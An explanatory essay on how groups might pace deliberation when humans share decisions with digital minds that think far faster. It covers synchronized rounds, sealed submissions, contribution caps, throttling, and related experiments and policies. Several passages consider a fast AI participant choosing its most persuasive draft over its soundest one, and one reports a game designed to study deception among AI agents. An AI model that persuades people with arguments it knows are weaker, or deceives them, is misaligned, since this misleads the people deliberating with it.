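# Pacing rules for deliberation among minds that think at different speeds

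## Deliberation among minds that think at different speeds

A pacing rule limits when, how often or how fast the participants in a discussion may think or contribute. Human institutions have many such rules. Parliaments limit speaking time, for example, and courts set filing deadlines. These rules work tolerably well, in part because all people think at roughly the same pace. That would change if people came to share decisions with digital minds, which run on computer hardware. A digital mind might be an artificial intelligence (AI) or an emulation, which engineers would make by copying the working structure of a particular human brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If some digital minds ran hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, they could do months or years' worth of thinking between two human replies.

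The difference in thinking speed would matter most in discussions of moral or political choices that a later generation could not easily undo. Several pacing rules might offset it, though some people would prefer no such rule.

### Speed and subjective time

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the clock of an ordinary processor ticks billions of times. This difference does not show how fast a digital mind would think, since imitating one neuron for one second may take a great many processor steps. But biology fixes the speed of a brain, whereas the operator of a digital mind can speed it up by running the same program on faster hardware. Some fast minds could also be former humans. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect that people who became emulations could gain "orders of magnitude increases in subjective mental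 speed".

Customers can already buy speed for an AI model on a very small scale. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that Anthropic offers for one of its strongest models, which runs the model up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", has worked out what a market in mental speed might look like.

Comparing fast and slow participants takes two clocks. Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it, the same for all participants in one place. Subjective time is the amount of thinking or experience a mind gets through. A mind's speed ratio, which is how many times faster than a typical human it thinks, connects them:

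subjective time = wall-clock time × speed ratio

A human has a speed ratio of 1. The formula follows Bostrom and Shulman, who state that "subjective time is proportional to speed of computation". On their view, running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, so an emulation that completes a day's worth of brain activity in one hour has experienced a full day.

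They propose the formula "very tentatively", and it assumes, controversially, that a mind can arise in any physical system with the right computational structure, including silicon. A reader who doubts that computers could have experiences can still use the formula to measure thinking alone. It is clearest for an emulation, because the original brain provides a baseline. An AI with a quite different design has no original brain to provide one. Philosophers also disagree about what felt duration is, which Mogensen (2023) discusses in *Welfare and felt duration*.

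The table shows how much subjective time each of three imaginary participants gets in three stretches of wall-clock time. A is a human, with a speed ratio of 1. B and C are digital minds, with ratios of 30 and 1,000.

| Participant | Speed ratio | One minute | An eight-hour night | A ten-day discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 minute | 8 hours | 10 days |
| B | 30 | 30 minutes | 10 days | 300 days |
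| C | 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 11 months | about 27 years |

If anything, these figures overstate how much A can think, since A has to sleep and eat. If A spends eight hours a day on the discussion and C never rests, then over ten days A puts in 80 hours of thought and C puts in 240,000, which is 3,000 times as many.

In a passage that Tomasik (2011) quotes in *Sentience and clock speed*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a mind like C, an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. The outside world would appear to have slowed down by a factor of a thousand. If A took five seconds to speak a sentence, C would wait well over an hour of subjective time for the end of it.

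No present AI model has an agreed speed ratio, but testers can measure how fast a model writes. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's strongest models, at 89 tokens per second on its high setting. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 4,000 words a minute. An adult reads about 240 words a minute and types perhaps 50, so the model writes about 17 times as fast as a person reads and about 80 times as fast as a person types.

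Models of this kind work through a problem before they begin to answer, and how long this takes has little to do with how fast they then write. The model therefore does not necessarily think 80 times faster than a person. On its high setting, Gemini 4 Carbon took about 152 seconds to start its answer. On its medium setting it took about 18 seconds, then wrote at almost the same rate as on high, 91 tokens per second, so timing only the writing would miss the difference. Tokens also can't be converted into human thoughts at a fixed rate. A model may use thousands of tokens on something a person sees at a glance, or settle in a few seconds a question that would take a person a week.

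### The long reflection

Much of the thinking about slow, careful, collective choice concerns the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord are its best-known advocates. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord described it as the second of three phases. Humanity would first bring the risk of extinction or permanent ruin under control. It would then enter a period of reflection "as long as it needs to be", and only afterwards start building the future it had settled on.

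In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years while holding off on settling other stars. He argued that, compared with a future of billions of years, such a delay would be like a person taking a few minutes to choose a career. *Long reflection*, an entry in an effective altruism community wiki, reports other suggested lengths, from centuries to millions of years. Hanson opposes the proposal in his critique, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*.

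The advocates want many different views in the discussion for several reasons. MacAskill hopes for a goal that people with very different values could all support, so that they could work towards it together. He also thinks agreement would be informative. If there is a correct moral view, he would hope that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is one. Ord wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power at the time. If people can't resolve a disagreement, he would settle for the best compromise they can reach.

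The role of digital minds is less settled. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill called it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgments or hand them over gradually. Bostrom and Shulman give digital minds a larger role and want superintelligent ones to "play a major role in shaping the future". They too want to avoid permanent choices early on and leave room for careful reflection, though they do not use the term "long reflection". They would also let a broad range of views, including religious ones, influence what happens.

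Speed affects both arrangements. Where AI systems only advise, the people who judge may receive far more arguments than they can read. If digital minds are full members, some members will have thought about each question for a thousand times as long as others. Neither MacAskill nor Ord addresses this in these interviews, but it affects what they hope for. Convergence is weaker evidence of truth if the slower participants gave way because they could not keep up, and a consensus shaped by who had the fastest hardware would resemble the truce that Ord wants to avoid. On the other hand, the purpose of deliberation is to think hard about difficult questions, and the fast minds would be doing most of that thinking.

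MacAskill has since suggested, in a footnote to Forethought's January 2026 essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, that the reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time", because superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain) could supply so much thinking. The extra thinking would come from both the number of minds and their speed. C could get through 10,000 years of subjective time in ten calendar years, while A would have had ten years to think. MacAskill did not say whose thinking would have to fill the shorter period, although the answer matters a great deal for the slower participants.

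### What a pacing rule might equalize

"Equal participation" can mean equal turns, equal volume or equal thinking, and a rule that secures one may not secure the others. Suppose A, B and C have ten days to discuss whether to allow an irreversible step, such as sending out the first settlements to other stars.

They might agree to each post one message a day. Everybody then has ten turns, and C cannot answer A forty times in a morning. But C's daily message could be 200,000 words long, and A would need about 14 hours to read it.

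Limiting each participant to 500 words a day would solve that problem, because A could read everything B and C wrote in about four minutes. But C would still have more than two and a half years of subjective time to write each day's 500 words, try hundreds of drafts and prepare a reply to any objection A might raise. A would see three contributions of the same length and might not know how differently they were produced.

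The three could equalize their thinking by each accepting a limit of ten days of subjective time. A would use this up in ten days, B in eight hours and C in a little over 14 minutes. This wouldn't by itself give them equal turns or equal volume. C could post everything it had to say in the first 15 minutes. The limit would also lose nearly all the thinking C could have contributed, which is a serious loss if C's thinking is good.

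Which kind of equality matters depends on what people fear. Those worried about a flood of text will care about equal volume, while those who suspect that long preparation wins arguments regardless of merit will care about equal thinking. Bostrom and Shulman come close to this issue when they argue that rights such as freedom of speech and freedom of thought need adapting for AIs with superhuman capabilities in those areas. They draw a comparison with campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. Such laws roughly address volume, but the comparison is not a proposal for any particular pacing rule.

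The main options are these:

- In synchronized rounds, every participant may contribute once, and nobody goes on until the round closes.
- Under a contribution cap, each participant may make only so many contributions, or contributions of only a certain length, in a given period.
- Throttling means running a fast mind more slowly than its hardware allows, so that it keeps to a clock it shares with the others.
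- A subjective-time budget gives each participant a fixed allowance of subjective time to spend on a question.
- Those who would leave speeds alone object that pacing rules create idle capacity, that is, thinking that participants could have done for the deliberation but that a rule prevented.

These ideas are scattered across several fields, and few writers have defended any of them for deliberation between people and much faster digital minds. Work on the wider question of how the two should live together is hardly more advanced. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, in an interview about a future shared with trillions of AI beings, that he had "no clue what that good society looks like". Much of the evidence on pacing comes from games, online platforms and small experiments, mostly designed for other purposes. It can show how people behave when a rule makes them wait or limits how much they may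 say. Applying it to A and C requires extrapolation, because no experiment has included a participant who could think for eleven months while another slept.

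## Making everyone contribute in synchronized rounds

Suppose A, B and C hold their discussion in an open chat, where anyone may post at any time. C posts a 500-word message, which A needs about two minutes to read. In those two minutes C experiences more than 33 hours, enough to write ten more messages and spend three hours on each. A then takes ten minutes to type a reply of the same length, which gives C about another week. A's reply may then answer a point that C dropped long ago.

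Synchronized rounds prevent this by making C wait for the next round before posting again, so it cannot reply ten times before A has read the first message. Everyone also writes from the same record, so when A objects to a claim, the others have not already moved on to a later version of it. When C answers A, C knows exactly what A could see while writing. Some trading venues similarly process orders in batches so that a trader gains nothing by submitting an order a fraction of a second sooner.

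### A game without rounds

AI models of different speeds have already played together without rounds. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) designed the game in *Four Bridges* to study deception, but they also measured how quickly each model acted. Four AI agents, each running on a different model, chose among four rooms. Three held food, which was worth most to an agent that had the room to itself. Any agent that chose the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. One agent knew which room this was, and the others did not know that any of them had this information. The agents had 35 seconds to exchange messages, then another 35 seconds in which they could also vote for a room. Eight models took turns in these roles over 392 games.

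The game continued whether or not a model had finished thinking, so slow models got fewer turns. The fastest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took a median of 2.4 seconds per turn and got a median of 13 turns per game. The slowest, Grok 4.6, took 8.7 seconds per turn and got 4 turns.

A model's speed was only weakly and irregularly related to its results. When the models did not know where the death room was, the fastest entered it in 33% of its games and the slowest in 39%, but the second fastest entered it in only 25% and another slow model in 34%. When they knew where it was, each model got a food room to itself in 86% to 100% of its games, and the faster models did no better than the slower ones.

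This is weak evidence against rounds. The fastest model was less than four times as fast as the slowest, and a game needed only a few messages. Casey and colleagues also note that they compared whole models, which differ in much more than speed.

They also accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline, without telling the agents, so that slow models would not count as absent. In a separate test, a modified model that took about 18 seconds to respond voted late in 15 of its 49 games and would have missed all 15 votes without the extension.

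A participant can also lose influence in ways that the score does not show. Claude Opus 5 was among the most assertive models in the game judging by what it wrote, but close to the middle judging by what the other agents received and when. The platform cut off long messages, and some messages arrived after the game had moved on. Rounds would prevent these late arrivals.

### One round, step by step

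A set of rules for A, B and C could borrow from games, group forecasting and computing, where people already use rounds. A clerk, who might be a person or a simple program, would run each round. If a round lasted a day, it might go like this:

1. **Opening.** The clerk publishes the question and the record so far, and announces that the round will close at five in the afternoon.
2. **Private writing.** Each participant writes one contribution without seeing what the others are writing.
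3. **Sealed submission.** Each participant submits a contribution that nobody else can read yet and that its author can no longer change.
4. **Simultaneous release.** At five o'clock the clerk publishes all the contributions at once.
5. **Reading period.** Nobody may submit anything until the slowest reader has had time to read everything, perhaps until the next morning.
6. **Next round.** The clerk adds the contributions to the record and opens the next round.

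If A misses the deadline, the clerk can hold the round open or close it without A. Holding it open protects A, but it also lets one absent member stop the whole discussion.

The reading period grows with the size of the group. With 1,000 participants writing 500 words each, A would need about 35 hours to read the contributions after every round.

Rounds also make conversation slow. If A asks C a question in the first round, C answers in the second and A can follow up in the third. Ten rounds therefore allow only five successive questions and answers. A misunderstanding that people can clear up in seconds in ordinary conversation could take two days.

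### Why the submissions are sealed

Without sealing, whoever wrote last would have an advantage. Suppose A submits at noon and C can read A's text at once. C has five hours before the deadline, or about seven months of subjective time, to write a rebuttal. At five o'clock the clerk would publish both texts together, and A would have to wait until the next day to respond. If nobody can read A's text before the deadline, C can answer it only in the next round, when A can also answer C.

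The simplest method is for everyone to trust the clerk to keep the texts secret. If they don't, they can use a hash function, which is standard software that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string.

Each participant first publishes only the string. Once all the strings are in, everyone publishes the texts, and anyone can run the hash function again to check that nobody has changed a word. If A's contribution were a short answer such as "yes" or "no", C could hash both words and see which one matched A's string, so A would add a long random number to the text before hashing it. C could still refuse to publish its text after seeing the others, but the group could treat that as a missed turn.

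Designers of online games worked on this problem because some players cheat by pretending to have a slow connection and holding back their move until they have seen everyone else's. *Cheat-Proof Playout for Centralized and Peer-to-Peer Gaming* proposed a protocol that provably prevents cheating but reduces performance somewhat. When every player has to wait for all the sealed moves, the game runs at the pace of the slowest connection.

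The same paper offers a faster version in which, as a lecture from the National University of Singapore explains, players wait for one another only when their moves could affect each other. In a large discussion, groups working on unrelated questions could likewise each run their own rounds and wait for each other only when one group needed another's conclusions.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed from the 1950s onwards, collects expert judgments in rounds. Participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers, and they answer again. After the last round, the organizer combines the answers into a group answer, often by taking the median.

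In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) gave reasons for each feature. Anonymity makes it harder for one person to dominate, and the summaries keep out irrelevant talk. Taking a median reduces the pressure to conform, because people can still disagree at the end. Dalkey noted that whoever talks most has a strong influence on a group's opinion, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. This would be a greater worry in a group that included C.

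In 1968 Dalkey's team tested the method on students, who estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered 20 questions, alternating between discussion and questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 questions and discussion to 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The team also compared first-round and second-round answers in 220 cases across the experiments. The group's median became more accurate in 89, became less accurate in 51, and stayed the same in 80.

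*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the studies available at the time. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. They did better than a simple pooling of separate answers in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group. Some structure seems to help, but it may not have to be rounds.

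Dalkey's results also suggest that the second answers were better because students had learned what others thought, which rounds allow, rather than from simply having another try. When students answered again without seeing a summary of the first round, the group did not improve. In one such experiment, nine answers got better and nine got worse, and in another, four got better and seven got worse.

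However, most of these students exchanged numbers, while people who deliberate mainly exchange reasons. In one experiment, Dalkey asked students with unusually high or low answers to explain them and passed the explanations on to the group, but this did not make the group more accurate.

The students also moved much more strongly towards the group's median than towards the truth, so their agreement grew faster than their accuracy. This matters for the long reflection because MacAskill would treat convergence as a sign that people had found a correct moral view. But people who can see the group's median may converge for other reasons.

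Finally, all the questions had factual answers. Dalkey mentioned some evidence that people expressing personal values hardly converge when they see what others said. If the same is true of deep moral disagreements, rounds could give everyone a hearing without bringing them much closer together.

### Waiting for the slowest

In a discussion with rounds, the fast participants spend most of their time waiting. Engineers have a similar problem when they train an AI model on many machines, called workers. Each worker processes some examples, and then the workers combine their results before taking the next step. Under a rule called a barrier, no worker starts the next step until all have finished the current one. Every worker then uses up-to-date results, but the fast ones have to wait for the slowest.

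Ho, Cipar and colleagues proposed a looser rule in *More Effective Distributed ML via a Stale Synchronous Parallel Parameter Server*. A worker may run ahead of the slowest one by at most a fixed number of steps, *s*. If *s* is 0, the rule is the same as a barrier. With a suitable *s*, training finished up to several times faster than with a barrier, and faster than when workers never waited. Workers complete fewer steps per minute with a barrier, but if they never wait, they may use results so outdated that each step achieves less.

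In a discussion, a lead of three would let C post three contributions before A posted one. If each took a day of subjective time, C would finish all three in a little over four minutes. It would then wait nearly 24 hours for A, and after that it could post only once each time A did. The looser rule would give C a head start, but in the long run C would contribute no more often than under a barrier.

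Chen, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Distributed Deep Learning via Worker-adaptive Batch Sizing*, describe the same limitation in AI training. A bounded lead works well when a machine falls behind only briefly. But if one machine is always slower, the fastest soon uses up its lead and has to wait at almost every step. The gap between A and C is also a lasting one.

The head start would also weaken the case for rounds, since A would join a discussion that C had already shaped, and C would have written its third contribution without seeing A's first. This does less harm in the system that Ho and colleagues built, because the workers' updates are added together and their order doesn't matter. Order matters a lot in an argument, where an objection makes sense only after the claim it answers.

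Sealing could reduce the harm to A. The lecture from the National University of Singapore shows how a player can send several sealed moves in advance and reveal each one only after everyone has sealed a move for that turn. C could submit three sealed contributions in the same way, but it would have to write all three before learning anything from A. That would suit background reports better than a debate.

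Chen and colleagues prefer to give slower machines less work, so that all finish each step at about the same time. In their tests this made training up to twice as fast. If A, B and C divided a 10,000-word round in proportion to their speeds, C would get about 9,700 words, B about 290 and A about 10. This is sensible for training a model, since it makes little difference which machine processes which example, but in a discussion it would defeat the purpose of including A.

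### Sleeping between turns

In Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Lockstep*, people live on 70,000 small worlds in deep space, so far apart that ships take decades to travel between them. The worlds agree by contract to put their whole populations into hibernation on the same schedule, so everyone sleeps while the ships travel. On the main schedule, according to Centauri Dreams' *Thoughts on Karl Schroeder’s ‘Lockstep’* (2014), people repeatedly sleep for 359 months and then wake together for one.

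This allows people on distant worlds to share one society. Travellers can sleep through a thirty-year journey, spend some time at their destination and return to find that the same amount of time has passed at home as for them (Schroeder, 2014). Trade becomes easier too. In a magazine article also titled *Lockstep*, like the novel, Schroeder (2014) considers a trading voyage that takes sixty years there and back. The wait for the ship would last most of a lifetime for people who stayed awake, but would feel like only about six months to people who slept for ten years at a time. Poor worlds can keep up because their machines go on gathering resources while everyone is asleep.

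People who join have to leave behind everyone who stays awake. Schroeder calculates that if one twin joined and the other stayed on Earth, the twin on Earth would die of old age within three of the other's waking months. Groups on different schedules also lose touch with each other, and the inhabitants of two neighboring cities could almost never meet.

The scheme keeps people in step because nobody gets extra time while the others sleep. Readers of Centauri Dreams soon asked how anyone could enforce it, since a world that stayed awake a little longer would get ahead. In a discussion with synchronized rounds, C could get ahead without breaking the rules, by thinking during every pause while A slept.

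### Unequal preparation

The main objection to rounds is that they leave this advantage in place. In a one-day round A has one day to prepare, B has 30 days and C has 1,000. C could spend all that time on its answer to a single question from A, and A would have a day to judge the result. Shorter rounds would not close the gap. In a one-hour round, C would still have about 42 days to A's one hour. (How long a round should last is a separate question.)

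Such long preparation would also make sealing less useful. C cannot read A's contribution before the deadline, but it could study everything A had written before and list the hundred things A was most likely to say next. It could then spend ten days preparing an answer to each and include the best ones in its own sealed contribution. If C guessed well, its rebuttal would appear at the same time as A's argument.

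Defenders of rounds can reply that the rule was meant to equalize turns, not preparation. Many human institutions make the same distinction. For example, a court may give both sides the same filing date even if one has a single lawyer and the other has fifty. C's extra preparation can also benefit A, who gets to read more carefully checked arguments.

We also don't know how much C would gain from so much time. When Dalkey varied how long students had to answer, their errors were smallest with about 30 seconds and larger with one or two minutes. He warned that these were simple questions and that harder ones could need longer, but he expected extra thinking to stop helping sooner than people usually suppose. An experiment that lasted minutes can't show whether C would reach that point after a week or after two years.

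The defence is most convincing if C uses its extra time to find better arguments. If C uses that time to make weak arguments persuasive, equal turns will not protect A, and the group would need a rule that limits how much C can think.

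## Limiting how much each participant may contribute

Before limiting how much C may think, a group could limit how much C may say. A can read about 240 words a minute, and no rule will raise that by much. Every message C posts takes up some of A's time, while C's private thinking takes up none. If the group is short of attention, it should limit how much participants post rather than how much they think.

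In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) study this shortage in online polls where voters read arguments submitted by other voters. They point out that once there are more arguments than anyone will read, some procedure has to choose which ones each voter sees, and that this choice has a large influence on the result. When they simulated a coalition flooding a poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, the share of current reasons that reached voters fell from 81% to 34%. Flooding therefore hides other people's reasons from readers, as well as wasting their time.

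Syed and colleagues want a published rule for choosing which arguments people see, and do not propose a cap. A version of the rule that adjusted for the number of different authors kept the share at 44%. A cap reduces how much people submit, and it must be stricter in a larger group. Suppose A is willing to read for two hours a day, or about 28,800 words. If only B and C are writing, each can have 14,400 words. If 1,000 others are writing, each can have about 29 words, which is one or two sentences, so somebody still has to choose what A reads.

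### Number, length and rate

A cap on the number of messages might give each participant 20 over the ten days, to use whenever they like. C would then have a reason to save its messages for the points that matter most, but a single message could still be as long as a book.

If each message were capped at 500 words, C could still split a 100,000-word book into 200 messages, and A would need seven hours to read them all.

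A cap on rate limits how much a participant may post in a moving window of time, such as 1,500 words in any 24 hours. Whenever C submits a message, the clerk's software adds up what C has posted in the previous 24 hours. If C posts 1,000 words at nine on Monday morning and 500 at three that afternoon, it can post nothing more until nine on Tuesday morning, when it may post another 1,000. A limit per calendar day would be simpler, but C could then post 1,500 words just before midnight and 1,500 more just after.

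Limiting both the number and length of contributions caps the total amount of text. The European Parliament (2025) does this for major interpellations, written questions that call for a written answer. Each may be at most 500 words, Parliament accepts at most 30 a year, and no political group may submit more than one a month. A person could read a year's worth in about an hour.

Such rules also need to define what counts as one contribution. The European Parliament limits some written questions to 200 words, and to three sub-questions so that nobody can pack ten questions into one.

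### Speaking time in the European Parliament

Parliaments have long rationed speech. The European Parliament's rules (2019) allowed Members to speak for up to one minute each on matters of political importance at the first sitting of each part-session. These speeches could take up no more than 30 minutes in all, which limited how long everyone had to listen. The one-minute limit let more Members speak within that time, but if each used the full minute, only 30 of more than 700 could speak. The President chose whom to call.

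For extraordinary debates, the rules of the European Parliament (2022) divided speaking time among the political groups and the Members who belonged to none. Dividing time by group makes a difference when many participants hold the same view. If 99 digital minds agreed with one another and A alone disagreed, the digital minds could write 99% of the discussion under an equal cap for each participant, but only half under an equal cap for each side. A cap for each side would also remove one reason to open several accounts, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a side.

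These limits, like a court's filing dates, do not restrict how much participants prepare. A Member may spend a month preparing a one-minute speech with the help of several assistants, although no Member has a thousand times as long to prepare as another.

A debating chamber also differs from an online discussion in that only one Member can speak at a time, so each Member's speech reduces the time left for the others. C's messages would take A time to read but would not stop A from posting, so the comparison with Parliament is strongest when A has to read everything.

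### AI participants in human conversations

In two recent experiments, researchers tried to keep an AI participant from dominating a conversation with people.

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of the party game Mafia, each with 7 to 12 players, in a chat where anyone could post at any time. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the rest are bystanders. Each day everyone discusses who the mafia might be and votes one player out, and each night the mafia eliminates a bystander. One player in every game was an AI agent running on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The human players knew an AI was taking part but not which player it was.

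The software repeatedly prompted the model to choose whether to speak or wait, and if it chose to speak, prompted it to write a message. With *n* players still in the game, an equal share of the messages is 1/*n*. The instructions encouraged the agent to talk more when it fell below that share and told it to let others have their turn when it rose above it. The software also delayed each message by one second per word to simulate typing, which slows a participant but doesn't cap its contributions.

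On average, the agent sent about as many messages as a human but more than twice as many words. It sent 4.28 messages per daytime phase, and the humans sent 4.54. But its messages averaged 10.67 words against the humans' 4.19, even though it was told to keep them very short and the software cut them off at 25 tokens. Multiplying these averages gives about 46 words per phase for the agent and 19 for a human.

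The agent won about as often as the humans did. After the games, the humans guessed which player was the AI, and 59.6% of their guesses were correct. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's timing was fairly humanlike, though with about eight players a random guess would be right only about 15% of the time.

The experiment did not test a cap. The agent was told to aim for an equal share but could exceed it. It never played without that target, and might have talked about as much if it had. Players also had a reason not to talk too much, since they often voted out whoever had sent the most messages.

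Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, used a firmer limit. They assigned 212 people to 92 three-member groups. In 28 groups all the members were human, and the other 64 each had two people and an AI agent running on GPT-5. The people did not know that this teammate was an AI. Half the agents were supportive and half were contrarian. Each group had ten minutes to chat and rank twelve items by their usefulness for surviving after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness.

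An agent could not post more than three messages in a row without a human posting. It also followed a schedule that gave it a 50% chance of posting at intervals of about 25 seconds, or roughly 12 messages in ten minutes. That would be close to an equal third of the groups' average of about 34 messages. At that pace, the two humans would together post about every 27 seconds and the agent about every 50, so the agent would seldom have reached three in a row. The schedule therefore probably restrained it much more than the three-message limit did.

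Yan and colleagues found that participation stayed balanced, but the agents changed how people argued. Supportive agents led groups to combine ideas and seek agreement, while contrarian ones led to more criticism and conflict. A participant with an equal share of the talk can evidently still have considerable influence. But all the agents had the same cap and schedule, so the experiment compared personalities rather than caps. Testing a cap would require running the same agent with and without it.

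### arXiv's limit on papers

Caps are also used outside experiments. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, limits how often each agent may post. A much larger case is arXiv, an online repository where researchers share papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each paper before it appears.

Since 1 October 2026, a researcher may submit only two papers per calendar month and have only three active submissions at a time. theHigherGeometer (2026) listed some of the details on the social network Mathstodon. The limit covers all subjects together, and rejected papers count towards it, so a careless submission uses half the monthly allowance. Papers that a co-author submits do not count.

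Boboris (2026) explained the policy in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writing that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce separate papers, and that moderators had to restrain only people well above it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt, so arXiv adopted the cap as a "stopgap" while it works out new standards and improves its moderation. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

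Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers. These papers took up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could be delayed for days or weeks. arXiv also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors splitting one study into several articles. It still lets authors use AI in their research if they disclose it and the work meets arXiv's standards. The policy therefore limits submissions without limiting how fast researchers work.

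According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. The cap limits papers per submitter, but the total also depends on how many people submit, so these figures alone do not show that the cap failed or that people evaded it.

The total number of papers can rise even when a cap reduces how many the most prolific people submit. Suppose that in one month 30,000 people submit one paper each and 2,500 people submit four each, making 40,000 papers. A monthly cap of two per person then cuts the second group's output from 10,000 papers to 5,000. If 37,000 other people submit one paper each the next month, the total rises to 42,000, even though everyone has obeyed the cap.

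Submissions had also been growing by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years, and nobody knows how many would have arrived in October without the cap. Since arXiv wanted to divide moderators' time more fairly, better evidence would be how many papers its heaviest users now submit and how long other authors wait.

The total does not rule out evasion either. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit their papers, which the rule allows.

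A deeper objection is that the cap protects the moderators but holds back science. Avasthi (2026) complains that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month, even though people working with AI can get from a question to a result in days. Likewise, if A's reading speed sets the cap, much of what C works out may never reach the others. The group could reduce this loss by capping only the messages that everyone must read and giving C an unlimited archive that nobody has to read. A could then look up the full argument behind any claim that seemed doubtful.

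### The best of many drafts

Even under a strict cap, C can choose what to post from far more drafts than A or B can write. Suppose each participant may post one 500-word message per calendar day, and each draft takes a day of subjective time. A can write one draft per calendar day, B 30 and C 1,000, and each posts its best. Suppose also they are equally able, so their drafts vary in quality around the same average.

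The table gives quality in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average. About two-thirds of drafts would fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 700 would be more than three above it.

| Participant | Drafts | Expected quality of the best one | Chance of writing the best draft of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | average | 0.1% |
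| B | 30 | 2.0 standard deviations above average | 2.9% |
| C | 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations above average | 97% |

If an average draft scored 50 points and the standard deviation were 10, A's message would score 50 on average, B's about 70 and C's about 82. Extra drafts help less and less. C writes 33 times as many drafts as B but scores only about 12 points higher. Writing a million drafts would raise C's score by only about 16 more points.

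The expected scores depend on three assumptions:

- Quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If there is a limit to how good 500 words can be, C may gain less.
- The drafts are independent. In reality, C's drafts would share its blind spots. If half the variance in quality came from something common to all of them, C's expected advantage would fall from 3.2 standard deviations to 2.3.
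- Each participant can tell which of its drafts is best. If C's ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the draft it picked would be 1.6 standard deviations above average.

The chances in the last column hold whether or not draft quality follows a bell curve, as long as the quality of each of the 1,031 drafts is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each draft is then equally likely to be the best, so C, who wrote 1,000 of them, has a 1,000 in 1,031 chance of having written the best one.

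C could probably also use its time better than by writing 1,000 separate drafts. It could do research or keep revising one draft, and the calculation leaves out what it would learn that way.

A also benefits if C picks its soundest draft. Reading all 1,000 drafts would take A about 35 hours, but under the cap C does the sorting and A reads for only two minutes. Boboris similarly presents arXiv's cap as a way to encourage good submissions as well as fair moderation.

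If C picks its most persuasive draft instead, how sound that draft is depends on the correlation between persuasiveness and soundness. With a correlation of 0.3, the draft would be 3.2 standard deviations more persuasive than average but only about one standard deviation sounder. A would get a better argument than usual but would probably trust it far too much. If the correlation were −0.3, because the most appealing arguments tended to oversimplify, the draft would be about one standard deviation less sound than average.

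It also matters whether the participants want the same thing. If they all want the safest route to another star, A has little reason to mind that C nearly always writes the best message. If they disagree about whether anyone should go, C's side would argue its case better in 97% of rounds, even if A's position were just as reasonable.

The archive could give A some protection if C had to put its discarded drafts there. B reads 30 times as fast as a human and could read all 1,000 drafts in a little over an hour. B could then tell A whether C had passed over a sounder argument for a more appealing one, though A would have to trust B.

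## Slowing fast minds to a common clock

C can write a thousand drafts a day because it thinks fast, and neither rounds nor caps change that. Throttling C to a speed ratio of 1 would limit it to one draft a day, the same as A, and give it no more time than A to prepare for an objection.

Throttling would also let A and C talk normally. C would experience A's five-second sentence as lasting five seconds instead of more than an hour. The two could interrupt each other. Five questions and answers might take ten minutes instead of the ten days they would take in daily rounds.

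C might even prefer being throttled. Otherwise it would experience a ten-day discussion as 27 years, and by the end might no longer care about the things it joined to defend. Few writers have argued for throttling in this setting, so this argument is a reconstruction of what a defender could say.

### Throttling, delaying and pausing

An operator can throttle C by running its program on slower hardware or giving it fewer processor steps per second. C then gets less thinking done each hour. If Bostrom and Shulman are right about subjective time, C would not feel slow to itself, and people would seem to it to move and talk at a normal speed.

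Delaying C's output is different because C still thinks at full speed. Software holds back each finished message for, say, an hour, which gives C nearly 42 days to plan its next one. The simulated typing in the Mafia experiment was a delay of this kind.

The operator could also pause C between sessions by stopping the program and restarting it later. C would not experience the gap. It would lose the thinking it could have done in that time, but still think at full speed during the sessions.

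On a day when A works on the question for eight hours, C would get the following amounts of thinking time:

| What the operator does | C's thinking time that day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 days |
| Holds each message for an hour | 1,000 days |
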